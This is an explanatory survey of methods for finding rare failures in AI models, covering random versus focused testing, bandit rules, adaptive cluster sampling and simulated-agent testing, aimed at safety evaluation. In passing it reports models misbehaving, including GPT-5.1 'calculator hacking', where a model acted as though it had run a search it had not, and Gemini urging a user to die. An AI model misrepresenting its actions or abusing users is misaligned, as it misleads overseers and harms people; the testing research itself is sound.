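# Broad and Focused Testing in the Search for Rare Failures of AI Models

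## Rare failures and the two stages of a search

A rare failure of an AI model is a bad response that occurs too seldom for ordinary testing to catch. Such failures are hard to find mostly because a model answers far more queries in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed language models at billions a day. Testers cannot run all of that traffic in advance, so they have to choose which queries to test. They can spread the tests widely over whatever users might ask, concentrate them where trouble seems likely, or spread them first and concentrate them afterwards.

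Google ran into this problem in May 2024, when it released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are short answers that a language model writes for the search page. Before the launch, Google's staff had tried to provoke bad answers, checked samples of typical queries, and run the feature on a share of live searches. After the launch, someone asked "How many rocks should I eat?", and the feature repeated satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google explained in *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, that almost nobody had asked the question before and that hardly any serious web page answered it. Google also found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries that produced an Overview.

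### Terms

The *target model* is the model being tested. The *budget* is the maximum number of queries to the target model, or their maximum cost. A *judge* decides whether a response is a failure, and may be a person, a program that compares the response with a known answer, or another model. Judges often need a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to grade harmfulness on five levels from 0 to 1, and counts a grade of 0.75 or more as a failure. A different cut-off would give different failure rates for the same responses.

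The *base rate* is the share of failures when the tester draws inputs at random from a stated population. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report base rates for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. Out of every 100,000 responses, their judge marked 63.4 as disallowed harassment and 3.7 as disallowed self-harm content. These rates exclude business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

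Failures are rarely spread evenly over the population. A *failure region* is a set of related inputs on which the target model fails more often than it does overall. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example in its account of how the company's models took to mentioning goblins in their metaphors. Responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. *Lift* is the failure rate among selected inputs divided by the rate among the inputs from which the tester selected them. Here it is 66.7 divided by 2.5, or about 27, so a tester who knew about the Nerdy setting could have found goblin mentions about 27 times as fast as one who sampled at random.

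A *failure mode* is a recurring kind of failure with a common pattern or cause, and it can span several regions. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes a mode, which describes how the model fails, from a topic, which describes only what the input is about. The goblin habit shows why a tester should also distinguish regions from modes. A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy setting, and the habit grew again in GPT-5.5, which never had that setting.

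### Two kinds of rarity

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The *per-query failure probability* is the chance that a sampled response to a given query is a failure. The base rate is the average of these probabilities over the population, weighted by how often users send each query.

A failure can be rare because the input is unusual, even if the model fails on it every time, or because an everyday input fails only once in thousands of samples. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about whole categories of queries. Suppose an odd question makes up one in a million queries and always fails, while a common question makes up 1% of queries and fails once in 10,000 samples. Each adds one in a million to the base rate, so random draws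 from user traffic will find either failure equally slowly. But a tester who already suspects the right question needs only one query to see the odd one fail, and about 30,000 repeats of the common one for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Most safety tests take only one or a few responses per query, so they reveal little about everyday inputs that fail occasionally. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 openly harmful requests, without using any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took a single response to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

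News reports of a failure often don't include enough information to tell which kind it was. In November 2024 a student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini chatbot for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it sent him a message that called him a burden on society and ended by asking him to die. Google said in a statement, reported in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses. That suggests an unlucky sample, but one transcript isn't enough to tell. Someone would have to replay the same conversation many times and count how often the model gives a similar response.

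The distribution of risk over queries has a *heavy tail* when a few queries account for much of the total failure probability. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk at deployment often comes from the riskiest few queries, and they use this pattern to forecast failures at query volumes far larger than those they tested.

### The cost of plain random testing

Suppose each test is an independent random draw from the population and fails with probability *p*. All *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance reaches 95% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which for small *p* is very close to 3/*p*, since ln 0.05 is about −3. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 300,000 tests.

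| Failure rate | Random tests for a 95% chance of one failure | Chance that 10,000 tests show one |
|---|---|---|
| 63.4 per 100,000 (harassment, GPT-5.4) | 4,700 | 99.8% |
| 3.7 per 100,000 (self-harm, GPT-5.4) | 81,000 | 31% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 0.1% |

Testers can reverse this calculation to interpret a clean result. If *n* random tests produce no failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After ten thousand clean tests, the rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 3,300, which would mean about 300 failures a day at a million queries a day.

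Finding a new kind of failure takes more than one instance, because somebody has to notice the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed they would recognise a new type of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times in their audit of about 700,000 sampled responses. They allowed for as many as ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any. The lowest rate they could detect within that limit was about 1 in 35,000. The 3/*n* rule, which requires only one failure of one type, would have given roughly 1 in 230,000. They say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of a million.

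All of this assumes that the tests are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption about repeated samples of one prompt, but warns that conditions on the provider's servers, among other things, can make the samples resemble each other. The tester then has less evidence than the same number of independent tests would provide.

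### Broad and focused stages

In a *broad stage*, the tester tries many different inputs to learn where failures may occur. In a *focused stage*, the tester concentrates on inputs chosen using earlier results, either writing variants of them or repeating them word for word. In a *staged search*, the tester uses the results of a broad stage to decide where to direct the tests in a focused stage.

The simplest staged search divides the queries between the broad and focused stages in advance. With 10,000 queries, a tester might use 6,000 on 300 topics, 20 queries each, and the other 4,000 on the ten topics with the most failures. This plan is easy to run and describe, but it can't correct for bad luck in the broad stage. A topic on which one query in a hundred fails has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 20 queries, and the tester then never returns to it.

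Adaptive plans alternate between the stages. Huang and colleagues' program ProbeLLM has a broad mode called Macro, which writes questions on topics unlike those already covered, and a focused mode called Micro, which takes an earlier question and changes a name or some other detail. The program stores its questions as a tree and scores each branch before choosing where to test next. The score is the branch's failure rate so far plus a bonus, β√(ln *N* / *n*), where *n* is the number of tests in that branch, *N* is the number in the larger branch that contains it, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours less-tested branches. Failures raise a branch's score, so the program tests that branch more. Each test also shrinks the branch's bonus, so when a branch stops producing failures, the program moves to one it has hardly tried.

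Rahn and colleagues also alternate, arguing that fixed test sets miss rare failures, while programs that optimise a single prompt find peculiar wordings that no user is likely to type. Their Query-Category Iteration keeps a pool of the queries that drew the worst responses and has a language model describe what those queries share, such as asking for a list of prison survival tools. It then writes new queries to fit parts of that description, along with others from categories picked at random.

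### What the tester wants

How good each of these plans is depends on the tester's goal, which may be to find a first failure, find many distinct failure modes, or estimate the probability of failure.

Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation call the search for a single failure *falsification*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as finding one course of events that makes the system break its specification. One counterexample proves that the system is unsafe in that respect, so it makes sense to follow the most promising lead and stop once a failure is found.

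For a tester who wants to find many failure modes, the same behaviour is wasteful. Huang and colleagues suggest a score that counts the failures found in each mode, up to a cap. With a cap of five, a search that finds 100 failures, all of one mode, scores 5, while a search that finds 20 failures spread evenly over ten modes scores 20.

Developers also have to decide when to stop looking for new failure modes. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compute an upper bound on the probability that the next test will show a failure mode nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can end when the bound drops below a chosen level. The developer must first define what counts as new, such as a failure outside every category seen so far or one that the existing fixes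 would not prevent. In its basic form, the method also needs test cases drawn at random from the system's expected use, which a focused search does not supply.

Focused testing misleads most when a tester uses its results, uncorrected, to estimate a probability. Someone who sampled only the Nerdy setting would have overstated the goblin rate 27-fold. Focused testing can also show a rate moving in the wrong direction. OpenAI keeps sets of "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in actual use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues compared these sets with a random sample of past conversations in which the new model wrote the next reply. Of 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random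 sample gave the right direction in 12 and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

Random sampling can find a failure but misjudge how often it occurs. The same OpenAI method would have caught "calculator hacking", a new misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and acted as though it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, however, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

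The goals partly overlap. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability, since a method that does this well must find failures along the way, and the most likely one is then easy to identify. The reverse does not hold, because methods built for falsification converge on a single failure mode and so represent the full range of failures poorly, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). A tester limited to a few hundred queries may still prefer falsification, because one failure is enough to prove a system unsafe, while estimating a small probability well usually takes many.

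### Local smoothness

Focused testing is useful only if *local smoothness* holds. This is the assumption that inputs close to a failure or a near-miss, by some stated measure of distance, have a higher chance of failing than the base rate. The assumption has two forms, and a tester may have good reason to make one but not the other.

One assumption is that inputs similar to a failure also fail. ProbeLLM's Micro mode relies on this when it changes a detail in a question that the target model got wrong. This approach needs only a judge that returns pass or fail, but the tester must already have a failure to start from.

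In the other form, near-misses lie close to failures, so a tester can make progress before anything has failed. The tester needs a *near-miss score*, a graded measure of how close a response came to failing. Physical systems often have one. Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. At equal height, a simulated flight that passes at 600 feet has come closer to breaking the rule than one that passes at 5,000, and the tester can vary the conditions of the closer flight next. Text has no such natural measure, so Rahn and colleagues trained models to grade how badly a response violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist". A tester can also sample responses to the same query repeatedly, since a query that fails in 3 of 1,000 samples is clearly more prone to failure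 than one that fails in none.

Both forms depend on how distance is measured. Huang and colleagues found that grouping failures by the wording of the question mostly groups them by topic and combines errors with different causes. They therefore add a description of the error before measuring how close two failures are. Closeness in meaning is also unreliable, because in experiments by Angell and colleagues, rewriting a query with no hostile intent could shift its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

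## What theory says about dividing a test budget

Statisticians, computer scientists and software engineers have studied how to divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality. Their results depend on different assumptions, and a small example shows which ones matter.

### 10,000 tests on 1,000 regions

Suppose a tester has sorted the possible inputs into 1,000 regions and can run 10,000 tests. In five regions 2% of tests fail, and in the other 995 none do. The tester doesn't know which regions contain failures or how many do.

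Spreading the tests evenly puts 10 in every region, so 50 land in bad regions. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

Now suppose the tester spreads 5,000 tests evenly, then runs the other 5,000 in a region where a test has failed. The broad stage now puts only 25 tests in bad regions, so the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.98^25, or 40%. If one does, the focused stage adds about 100 failures. In the other 60% of cases, the tester picks a region at random and almost always picks a harmless one. The plan therefore finds about 40 failures on average, but it usually finds none.

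This plan is weak because it fixes the time of the switch in advance. A tester who stays broad until something fails, and only then focuses on that region, keeps the 64% chance and averages about 75 failures, but they all come from one region. A tester who wants to find many failure modes does better by never focusing. Spreading the tests evenly finds an average of 0.91 bad regions out of five, compared with 0.64 for the plan that focuses on the first one found.

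None of these plans raises the chance of a first failure above 64%, because until something fails, pass/fail results look the same in every region. A near-miss score can reveal differences between regions before any test fails. Suppose the tester scores the five broad-stage responses from each region this way, then runs 100 tests in each of the 50 regions with the worst scores. If those 50 include four of the five bad regions, the second half should produce 4 × 100 × 0.02 = 8 more failures, and the tester will almost certainly find at least one.

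If the score is unrelated to failure, the 50 regions are a random draw. The expected number of failures is 1, the same as with even spreading, but the chance of finding any drops to 52% because the failures are clumped. Usually none of the 50 regions is bad, but occasionally one is, and the model fails there several times. If the score ranks the bad regions low, only the broad half of the budget can find failures, and the chance of finding any is 40%.

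| Plan for 10,000 tests | Chance of any failure | Expected failures | Expected bad regions found (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 64% | 1 | 0.91 |
| Half broad, half on a region that failed | 40% | 40 | 0.48 |
| Broad until the first failure, then that region | 64% | 75 | 0.64 |
| Half broad, half on 50 regions; score catches 4 bad ones | over 99.9% | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, with a score unrelated to failure | 52% | 1 | 0.68 |
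| The same, with a score that misses every bad region | 40% | 0.5 | 0.48 |

A score doesn't have to be very good to be worth using. If it selects each bad region independently with probability *s*, the chance of finding at least one failure is the same as with even spreading when *s* is about 11%. Random selection would pick each bad region with probability 5%, so the score breaks even when it is about 2.2 times as likely as random selection to pick a bad region.

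Counting failures therefore helps a tester find more cases of a failure that has already appeared, but finding the first case sooner requires a score that is informative before any test has failed.

### Why random order is hard to beat without structure

An extreme case shows why the tester needs that information. Suppose exactly one of *N* possible inputs fails, it fails every time, it is equally likely to be any of them, and each test returns only pass or fail. Every result is a pass until the tester hits the failing input, so an adaptive plan is equivalent to a list of inputs chosen beforehand. Testing any *n* different inputs, in any order, finds the failing one with probability *n*/*N*. With a million possible inputs and 10,000 tests, that is 1%.

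Random order gives the same *n*/*N* chance of finding the failure wherever it is, whereas any fixed list does badly if the failure is near the end. A tester can do worse than random order by repeating inputs, but cannot do better on average without more information. For example, if each passing test also showed whether the failing input came earlier or later in a known ordering, 20 tests would be enough to find it among a million inputs.

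Knowing that failures sit next to each other is of limited help until a test has failed. Suppose the failing inputs form one solid block that covers a share θ of the input space, and the tester knows its shape and size but not its position. Independent random tests need 1/θ tries on average to hit it. Each passing test rules out at most a share θ of the possible positions, so even a perfect plan needs about half as many tries on average. For a block covering a thousandth of the space, the average falls from 1,000 tests to about 500.

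Software engineers have tried to achieve that saving with adaptive random testing, which places each new test far from the earlier ones. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) works out how much a tester could gain from assumptions about the shape, size and orientation of failure patterns, and concludes that some existing methods come close to that limit without such assumptions. The critical study *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness* also counts computing time. On one well-known small program, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while spacing the tests out took prohibitively long. For a fixed small number of tests, spacing them out made finding a failure only slightly more likely.

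Before the first failure, a tester can use local smoothness to avoid inputs close to those that passed, which saves at most half the tests in the single-block case. Once a failure is found, searching near it can save many more.

### Bandit rules

The usual mathematical model for choosing where to test next is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each machine, or *arm*, corresponds to a region, each pull to a test, and each payout to a failure found. Theorists measure a rule for choosing arms by its *regret*, which is the expected payout of pulling the best arm every time minus the rule's own expected payout. In the example above, testing a bad region from the start would yield 200 failures. The plan that stays broad until its first find yields about 75, so its regret is about 125.

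An *explore-then-commit* rule tries the arms in turn, picks the one that looks best, and pulls only that arm from then on. A staged search with a single switch has this form. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, work out what the commitment costs in the simplest case. There are two arms, their payouts follow normal distributions with variance 1, and the player knows the total number of pulls *T*. If Δ is the difference between the two average payouts, the regret of a good rule grows like a constant times ln(*T*)/Δ. The constants are:

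| | Explore for a fixed time, then commit | Explore until the evidence is strong, then commit | Never commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ known in advance | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Δ unknown | no suitable length | 4 | 2 |

A player who knows Δ can cut the regret to a quarter by using the results so far to decide when to stop exploring, instead of fixing the length in advance. Never committing to one arm halves the remaining regret, since an arm that looked good early may disappoint later, and a committed player cannot switch back. Testers of AI models almost never know Δ, and without it they have no sound way to choose a fixed length for the exploration, because the right length depends on Δ.

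The factor of two comes from having only one switch. *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) describes a rule that explores and commits twice and, for very large *T*, matches the best rules that never commit. But in experiments its regret was far higher than that of an ordinary rule of the kind described next, so the guarantee helps little at realistic budgets.

*Upper-confidence-bound* rules, or UCB rules, are the standard way to avoid committing. The player gives each arm *k* the score

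*f*ₖ/*n*ₖ + √(2 ln *t* / *n*ₖ)

and pulls the arm with the highest. Here *n*ₖ is the number of tests so far in region *k*, *f*ₖ is the number of failures among them, and *t* is the number of tests in all regions together. ProbeLLM's branch score has the same form, a failure rate plus a bonus, with β in place of √2. The sum is an optimistic estimate of how bad the region could be.

This formula is far too optimistic for rare failures. After 10 tests in each of 1,000 regions, the bonus is √(2 × 9.21 / 10), or about 1.36, while the true failure rate of a bad region is 0.02. A single region would need about 46,000 tests, more than four times the whole budget, for its bonus to fall to 0.02. A region that has just produced one failure in 10 tests gets about two extra tests, and if both pass, it goes back into the queue. The rule therefore spreads tests almost evenly.

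A bound designed for pass/fail results is much tighter. It follows the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, but rules out a failure rate only if a run with no failures would have a chance of 1 in *t* or less at that rate, instead of 1 in 20. At *t* = 10,000, ruling out a rate of 2% takes 456 tests without a failure, which is feasible for each of 20 regions but not for each of 1,000. Users can also shrink the bonus by hand, as ProbeLLM allows through its constant β, but the search may then give up on a failure-prone region because its first tests happen to pass.

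Regret also gives the hundredth failure in a region the same weight as the first, so a rule with low regret suits a tester who wants many examples of a failure, perhaps to train the model to avoid it. A tester looking for new failure modes needs a different reward, such as the capped count Huang and colleagues suggest.

### Searching for the worst case

Sometimes the tester cares only about the single worst response, not the average. In *Extreme bandits*, which first appeared in 2014, Carpentier and Valko (2026) judge a rule by the largest value it finds in *n* pulls. They compare that value with the largest one expected from pulling only the arm with the heaviest tail, which is the best arm for this purpose.

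They assume that each arm's values follow an approximate power law, where the chance of a value above *x* is close to *Cx*^(−α) when *x* is large. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The largest of *n* values averages about (*Cn*)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. This grows faster with *n* when α is smaller, so an arm with a heavier tail eventually has a larger expected maximum than an arm with a higher average.

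In one of their simulations, for example, one arm has α = 1.5 and an average of 3. A second arm returns zero 80% of the time and otherwise draws from a distribution with α = 1.1, for an average of 2.2. An ordinary UCB rule settles on the first arm because its average is higher. But over 10,000 pulls, the formula gives an expected maximum of about 1,240 for the first arm and about 10,500 for the second. Rare enormous values inflate the larger figure, but the second arm also has the higher median maximum, at about 1,400 against 590.

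Carpentier and Valko's rule, ExtremeHunter, first pulls every arm a minimum number of times and estimates each arm's α and *C*. It then keeps pulling the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of the expected maximum. It beat ordinary UCB in that simulation and on network traffic records from five laptops, where the aim was to find the largest bursts of activity. When the arm with the heaviest tail also had the highest average, UCB did well too and identified that arm sooner than ExtremeHunter did.

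ExtremeHunter's guarantee requires α above 1 for every arm, and the user must know in advance how quickly the tails settle into a power law, which cannot be learned from the data. According to *Max K-armed bandit* (2017), no rule can guarantee vanishing regret for unbounded values without some strong assumptions about their distributions. The same paper offers a simple explore-then-commit rule with the same guarantee as ExtremeHunter, so committing to one arm seems to do less harm when only the maximum counts. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) instead proposes a method that assumes no particular distribution and is meant for both light and heavy tails.

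None of this changes the choice of region when results are pass/fail, because the region with the highest failure rate is also the one most likely to produce a first failure. The distinction matters with a graded score, when one region draws mildly bad answers all the time and another draws harmless answers with a very rare terrible one. A UCB rule applied to average grades would keep selecting the mildly bad region. But grades usually have a ceiling, like the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale that Angell and colleagues used, and a score with a ceiling can follow a power law only up to that ceiling. The advice to rank regions by their worst responses still applies to such scores, but without the mathematical guarantee.

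### Bounded slope

The bandit rules so far treat each region separately, so a failure in one gives no information about the next. *Lipschitz* bandits add a distance between arms and assume that the average payout cannot change faster than a fixed slope:

|μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *y*)

Here μ(*x*) is the failure rate at point *x* and *L* is the steepest slope allowed. This condition is a strict version of local smoothness. If *L* is 0.1 and the failure rate at some point is zero, no point within a distance of 0.2 can fail more than 2% of the time. A point measured accurately and found to have almost no failures therefore guarantees low failure rates nearby, and a point with a high failure rate guarantees elevated ones.

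The simplest way to use the assumption is to lay an even grid over the space and run an ordinary bandit rule on the grid points. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) criticizes this approach for ignoring distance once the grid is in place, and proposes a *zooming algorithm*. The algorithm starts with a few points and surrounds each with a ball whose radius is the current uncertainty about its payout. It keeps testing the point with the best optimistic score. More tests shrink that point's ball, and when the balls no longer cover the space, the algorithm adds a new point in the gap. Because testing concentrates near high payouts, new points gather there and the rest of the space stays coarsely covered. Testing therefore moves from broad to focused without the tester having to choose when to switch.

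*Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) bounds the regret after *t* tests by roughly *t*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. Here *d* is the *zooming dimension*, which measures how many small balls it takes to cover the points whose payouts are close to the best. If those points fill only a small part of the space, *d* can be much lower than the dimension of the whole space. For 10,000 tests, the expression gives 100 when *d* is 0, 464 when *d* is 1, and about 4,600 when *d* is 10, which allows a loss equal to nearly half the budget.

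This theory is difficult to apply to language because text can vary in a great many ways and nobody knows *L* for a given model and measure of distance. Angell and colleagues' rewrites, which had no hostile intent but changed failure probabilities by orders of magnitude, suggest that *L* can be large. A large *L* makes the assumption almost useless, because a clean point then clears only a tiny neighbourhood. The zooming analysis tolerates a relaxed version of the condition, so it can still hold if failure rates change steeply in a few places. How smooth failure rates are around real failures has to be measured.

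### Sampling around each find

Ecologists have long faced a similar problem, because a rare bird may be absent from most of the sites in a survey and common around the few where it lives. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) proposes a design for such cases. The surveyor draws a random sample of sites and adds the neighbours of any site that contains the species. The surveyor then does the same for the added sites, and continues until no new site contains the species. In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 squares on a map of 400 grows to 45.

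The ordinary sample average no longer gives a good estimate of the overall average, because the sample contains too many squares from inside clusters. Thompson corrects for this by weighting each find inversely to its chance of entering the sample. A cluster of *m* occupied squares enters if any of its squares is among the *n*₁ initial ones, out of *N* in total. The probability of this is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*₁)/C(*N*, *n*₁), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* squares from *a*. Bigger clusters are more likely to enter, so their squares get less weight. Empty squares count only if they were in the initial sample.

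With that correction the estimate is unbiased for any population, but it is not always more precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. For one of Thompson's estimators, the design is more precise only if the values inside each cluster vary enough. One map had only 9 of its 400 squares occupied, in two tight clusters with over 80 animals or objects at the centre of each and far fewer around it. On that map, the design was between 2.8 and 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling, depending on the size of the initial sample.

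The results are less favourable for pass/fail testing. Thompson repeated the calculation on a map with 21 occupied squares in three clusters, recording only whether each square was occupied. All values inside a cluster are then the same, so the estimator that depends on their variation can never outperform simple random sampling. The better estimator, which uses the weights above, matched simple random sampling only at about 50 initial squares, or 76 squares in total, which is 19% of the map and a larger share than any tester of a language model could cover.

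On the same map, an adaptive design that starts with ten squares samples about 18 on average and finds about 3.9 occupied ones, while 18 squares drawn at random contain about one. However, the adaptive design's estimate of the occupied share has a 72% higher variance, and its chance of finding anything is 42%, against 63% for the random squares. These chances are close to the 40% and 64% in the 1,000-region example. In both cases, the adaptive design's chance is lower because tests used near a find are no longer available for making the first one.

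To apply the design to language models, a tester has to decide what counts as a neighbour, such as a paraphrase or a question on the same topic. The weights are correct for any definition chosen beforehand, provided that the relation is symmetric and the tester follows every cluster to its edge. If the definition doesn't group failures together, the extra tests find few additional failures.

### Random against systematic testing

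The analysis so far assumes that every test takes the same amount of time. In practice, a carefully chosen test often takes longer than a random one, because a person or program has to work out what to try. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) ask how much longer a chosen test can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

They divide a program's inputs into *k* groups, within which either every input triggers the same error or none does. Random testing takes one unit of time per input and may hit the same group many times. Their idealised systematic method takes *c* units per input and tests exactly one input from each group, in random order, so the number of groups covered grows linearly with time. Random testing covers groups faster at first, because its tests are quicker and nearly every one hits a new group, but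 it slows down as repeats become common.

The more inputs a tester wants to cover, the longer a systematic test can take, relative to a random one, before random testing becomes faster. With groups of equal size, the two methods cover 80% of the inputs in the same time if a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. For 99% coverage, the break-even ratio is 4.65. Böhme and Paul also prove a general upper limit on this ratio of 1/(*ex*(1 − *x*)) for covering a share *x* of the inputs, where *e* is about 2.718. The limit is about 37 at 99% coverage, but the actual ratio never exceeded 7 in their simulations.

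They then combine the two methods in a hybrid that tests at random until the expected wait for a new group exceeds *c*, then switches to the systematic method. With equal groups, the switch comes after *k*(1 − 1/*c*) groups. For 1,000 groups and *c* = 5, random testing covers the first 800 in about 1,600 units of time, and systematic testing covers the last 200 in another 1,000. The total is about 2,600, compared with 5,000 for the systematic method alone and about 7,500 for random testing alone. The broad stage saves time here because random tests are quicker and cover most groups before new ones become hard to find.

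Random testing does worst when the groups are very unequal. In one simulation, a few groups covered most of the inputs, while the majority each covered less than a millionth. On average, 10,000 random tests found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors, and systematic testing could find as many in the same time even if each test took 100 times as long. A tester looking for failures on unusual inputs is in a similar position, provided that a method exists for listing the unusual groups. In Böhme and Paul's ideal method, the groups are known in advance. Real methods rely on guesses about the groups, so they skip some and test others twice, which reduces how much extra time per test is worth spending.

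Lift gives a simpler version of the same comparison. If a focused test costs *c* times as much as a random one, it produces more failures for the money only when its lift is greater than *c*. The good near-miss score in the 1,000-region example has a lift of 16, since it puts four-fifths of the bad regions into a twentieth of the total. If each focused test cost ten times as much as a random one, testing with this score would still produce more failures for the money, while testing with a score whose lift is 3 would produce fewer.

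Böhme and Paul also assume that errors are deterministic, so that one test shows whether a whole group fails. This assumption rarely holds for language models. In the 1,000-region example, testing every region once would complete a systematic pass but have less than a 10% chance of revealing any failure. A 95% chance of exposing a given bad region requires 149 tests in that region, and running that many in every region would take 149,000 tests, about 15 times the budget.

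## Experiments on simulated driving and control agents

Simulated cars and robots fit the assumptions of this theory better than language models do. Their test inputs are numbers, such as speeds, distances and joint angles, which a tester can change by any amount. The simulator also provides a near-miss score, such as the smallest gap between two cars. When runs take little compute, researchers can repeat them millions of times to measure the true failure rate, then check a search method against it.

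### Failure predictors trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared random and guided testing on two tasks. In one, an agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. Both kinds of agent were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 random starts. A random tester would need over 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than the agent had in training.

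A program can't learn to predict failures from so few examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

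| Median agent | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

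The size of the gain depends on whether it is measured in runs or in time. On the humanoid task, the predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a failure about 3,100-fold, but the time only 61-fold, because training the predictor took 70 minutes. The gain was also smaller for estimating the failure rate. Getting within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 34 times fewer runs. Uesato and colleagues made these estimates with importance sampling, which tests risky inputs more often and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. They checked the results against 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs.

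They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This took about 10,000 runs to find a failure for the typical humanoid agent, but no old failure recurred for one humanoid agent or for any of the driving agents. An agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on and still fail on others.

The predictor works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the failures change by rerunning recorded starting conditions with the finished agents. The finished agents passed in about 60% of the recorded failure cases in a parking task and a humanoid task, and in nearly 40% in a driving task. They also failed from some starts that had previously passed, and in the driving task these new failures outnumbered the repaired ones.

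Training records helped find new failures. Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures that were not already in the training log. In the parking task, where 1.4% of cases failed, random testing found an average of 0.5 new failures and their best method found 14.5. Their predictor predicts each step of a run, while earlier predictors, such as Indago from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), estimate the chance of failure directly from the starting conditions. The best of the earlier predictors found 11.2 new failures. The 50-run budget doesn't include the computation needed to train and query the predictors.

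Xu and colleagues also compared a broad and a focused way to use the same predictor. The broad way scores 3,000 random candidates and runs the 50 riskiest. The focused way starts from recorded failures and changes them to raise the predicted risk. In the parking task, the focused way found 14.5 new failures and the broad way found 6.6. In the driving task, the broad way found more, 12.2 to 4.7, because the focused way used much of its budget reproducing failures already in the log.

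### Training the traffic to cause crashes

A predictor of this kind is used only to choose how a test starts. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, also control what happens during the test. They train the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres when these are likely to cause a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because almost every moment of driving is safe and contains no information about crashes. Their *dense* version removes the safe moments from the training data and joins the rest together. For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, it removed 99.78% of the time steps.

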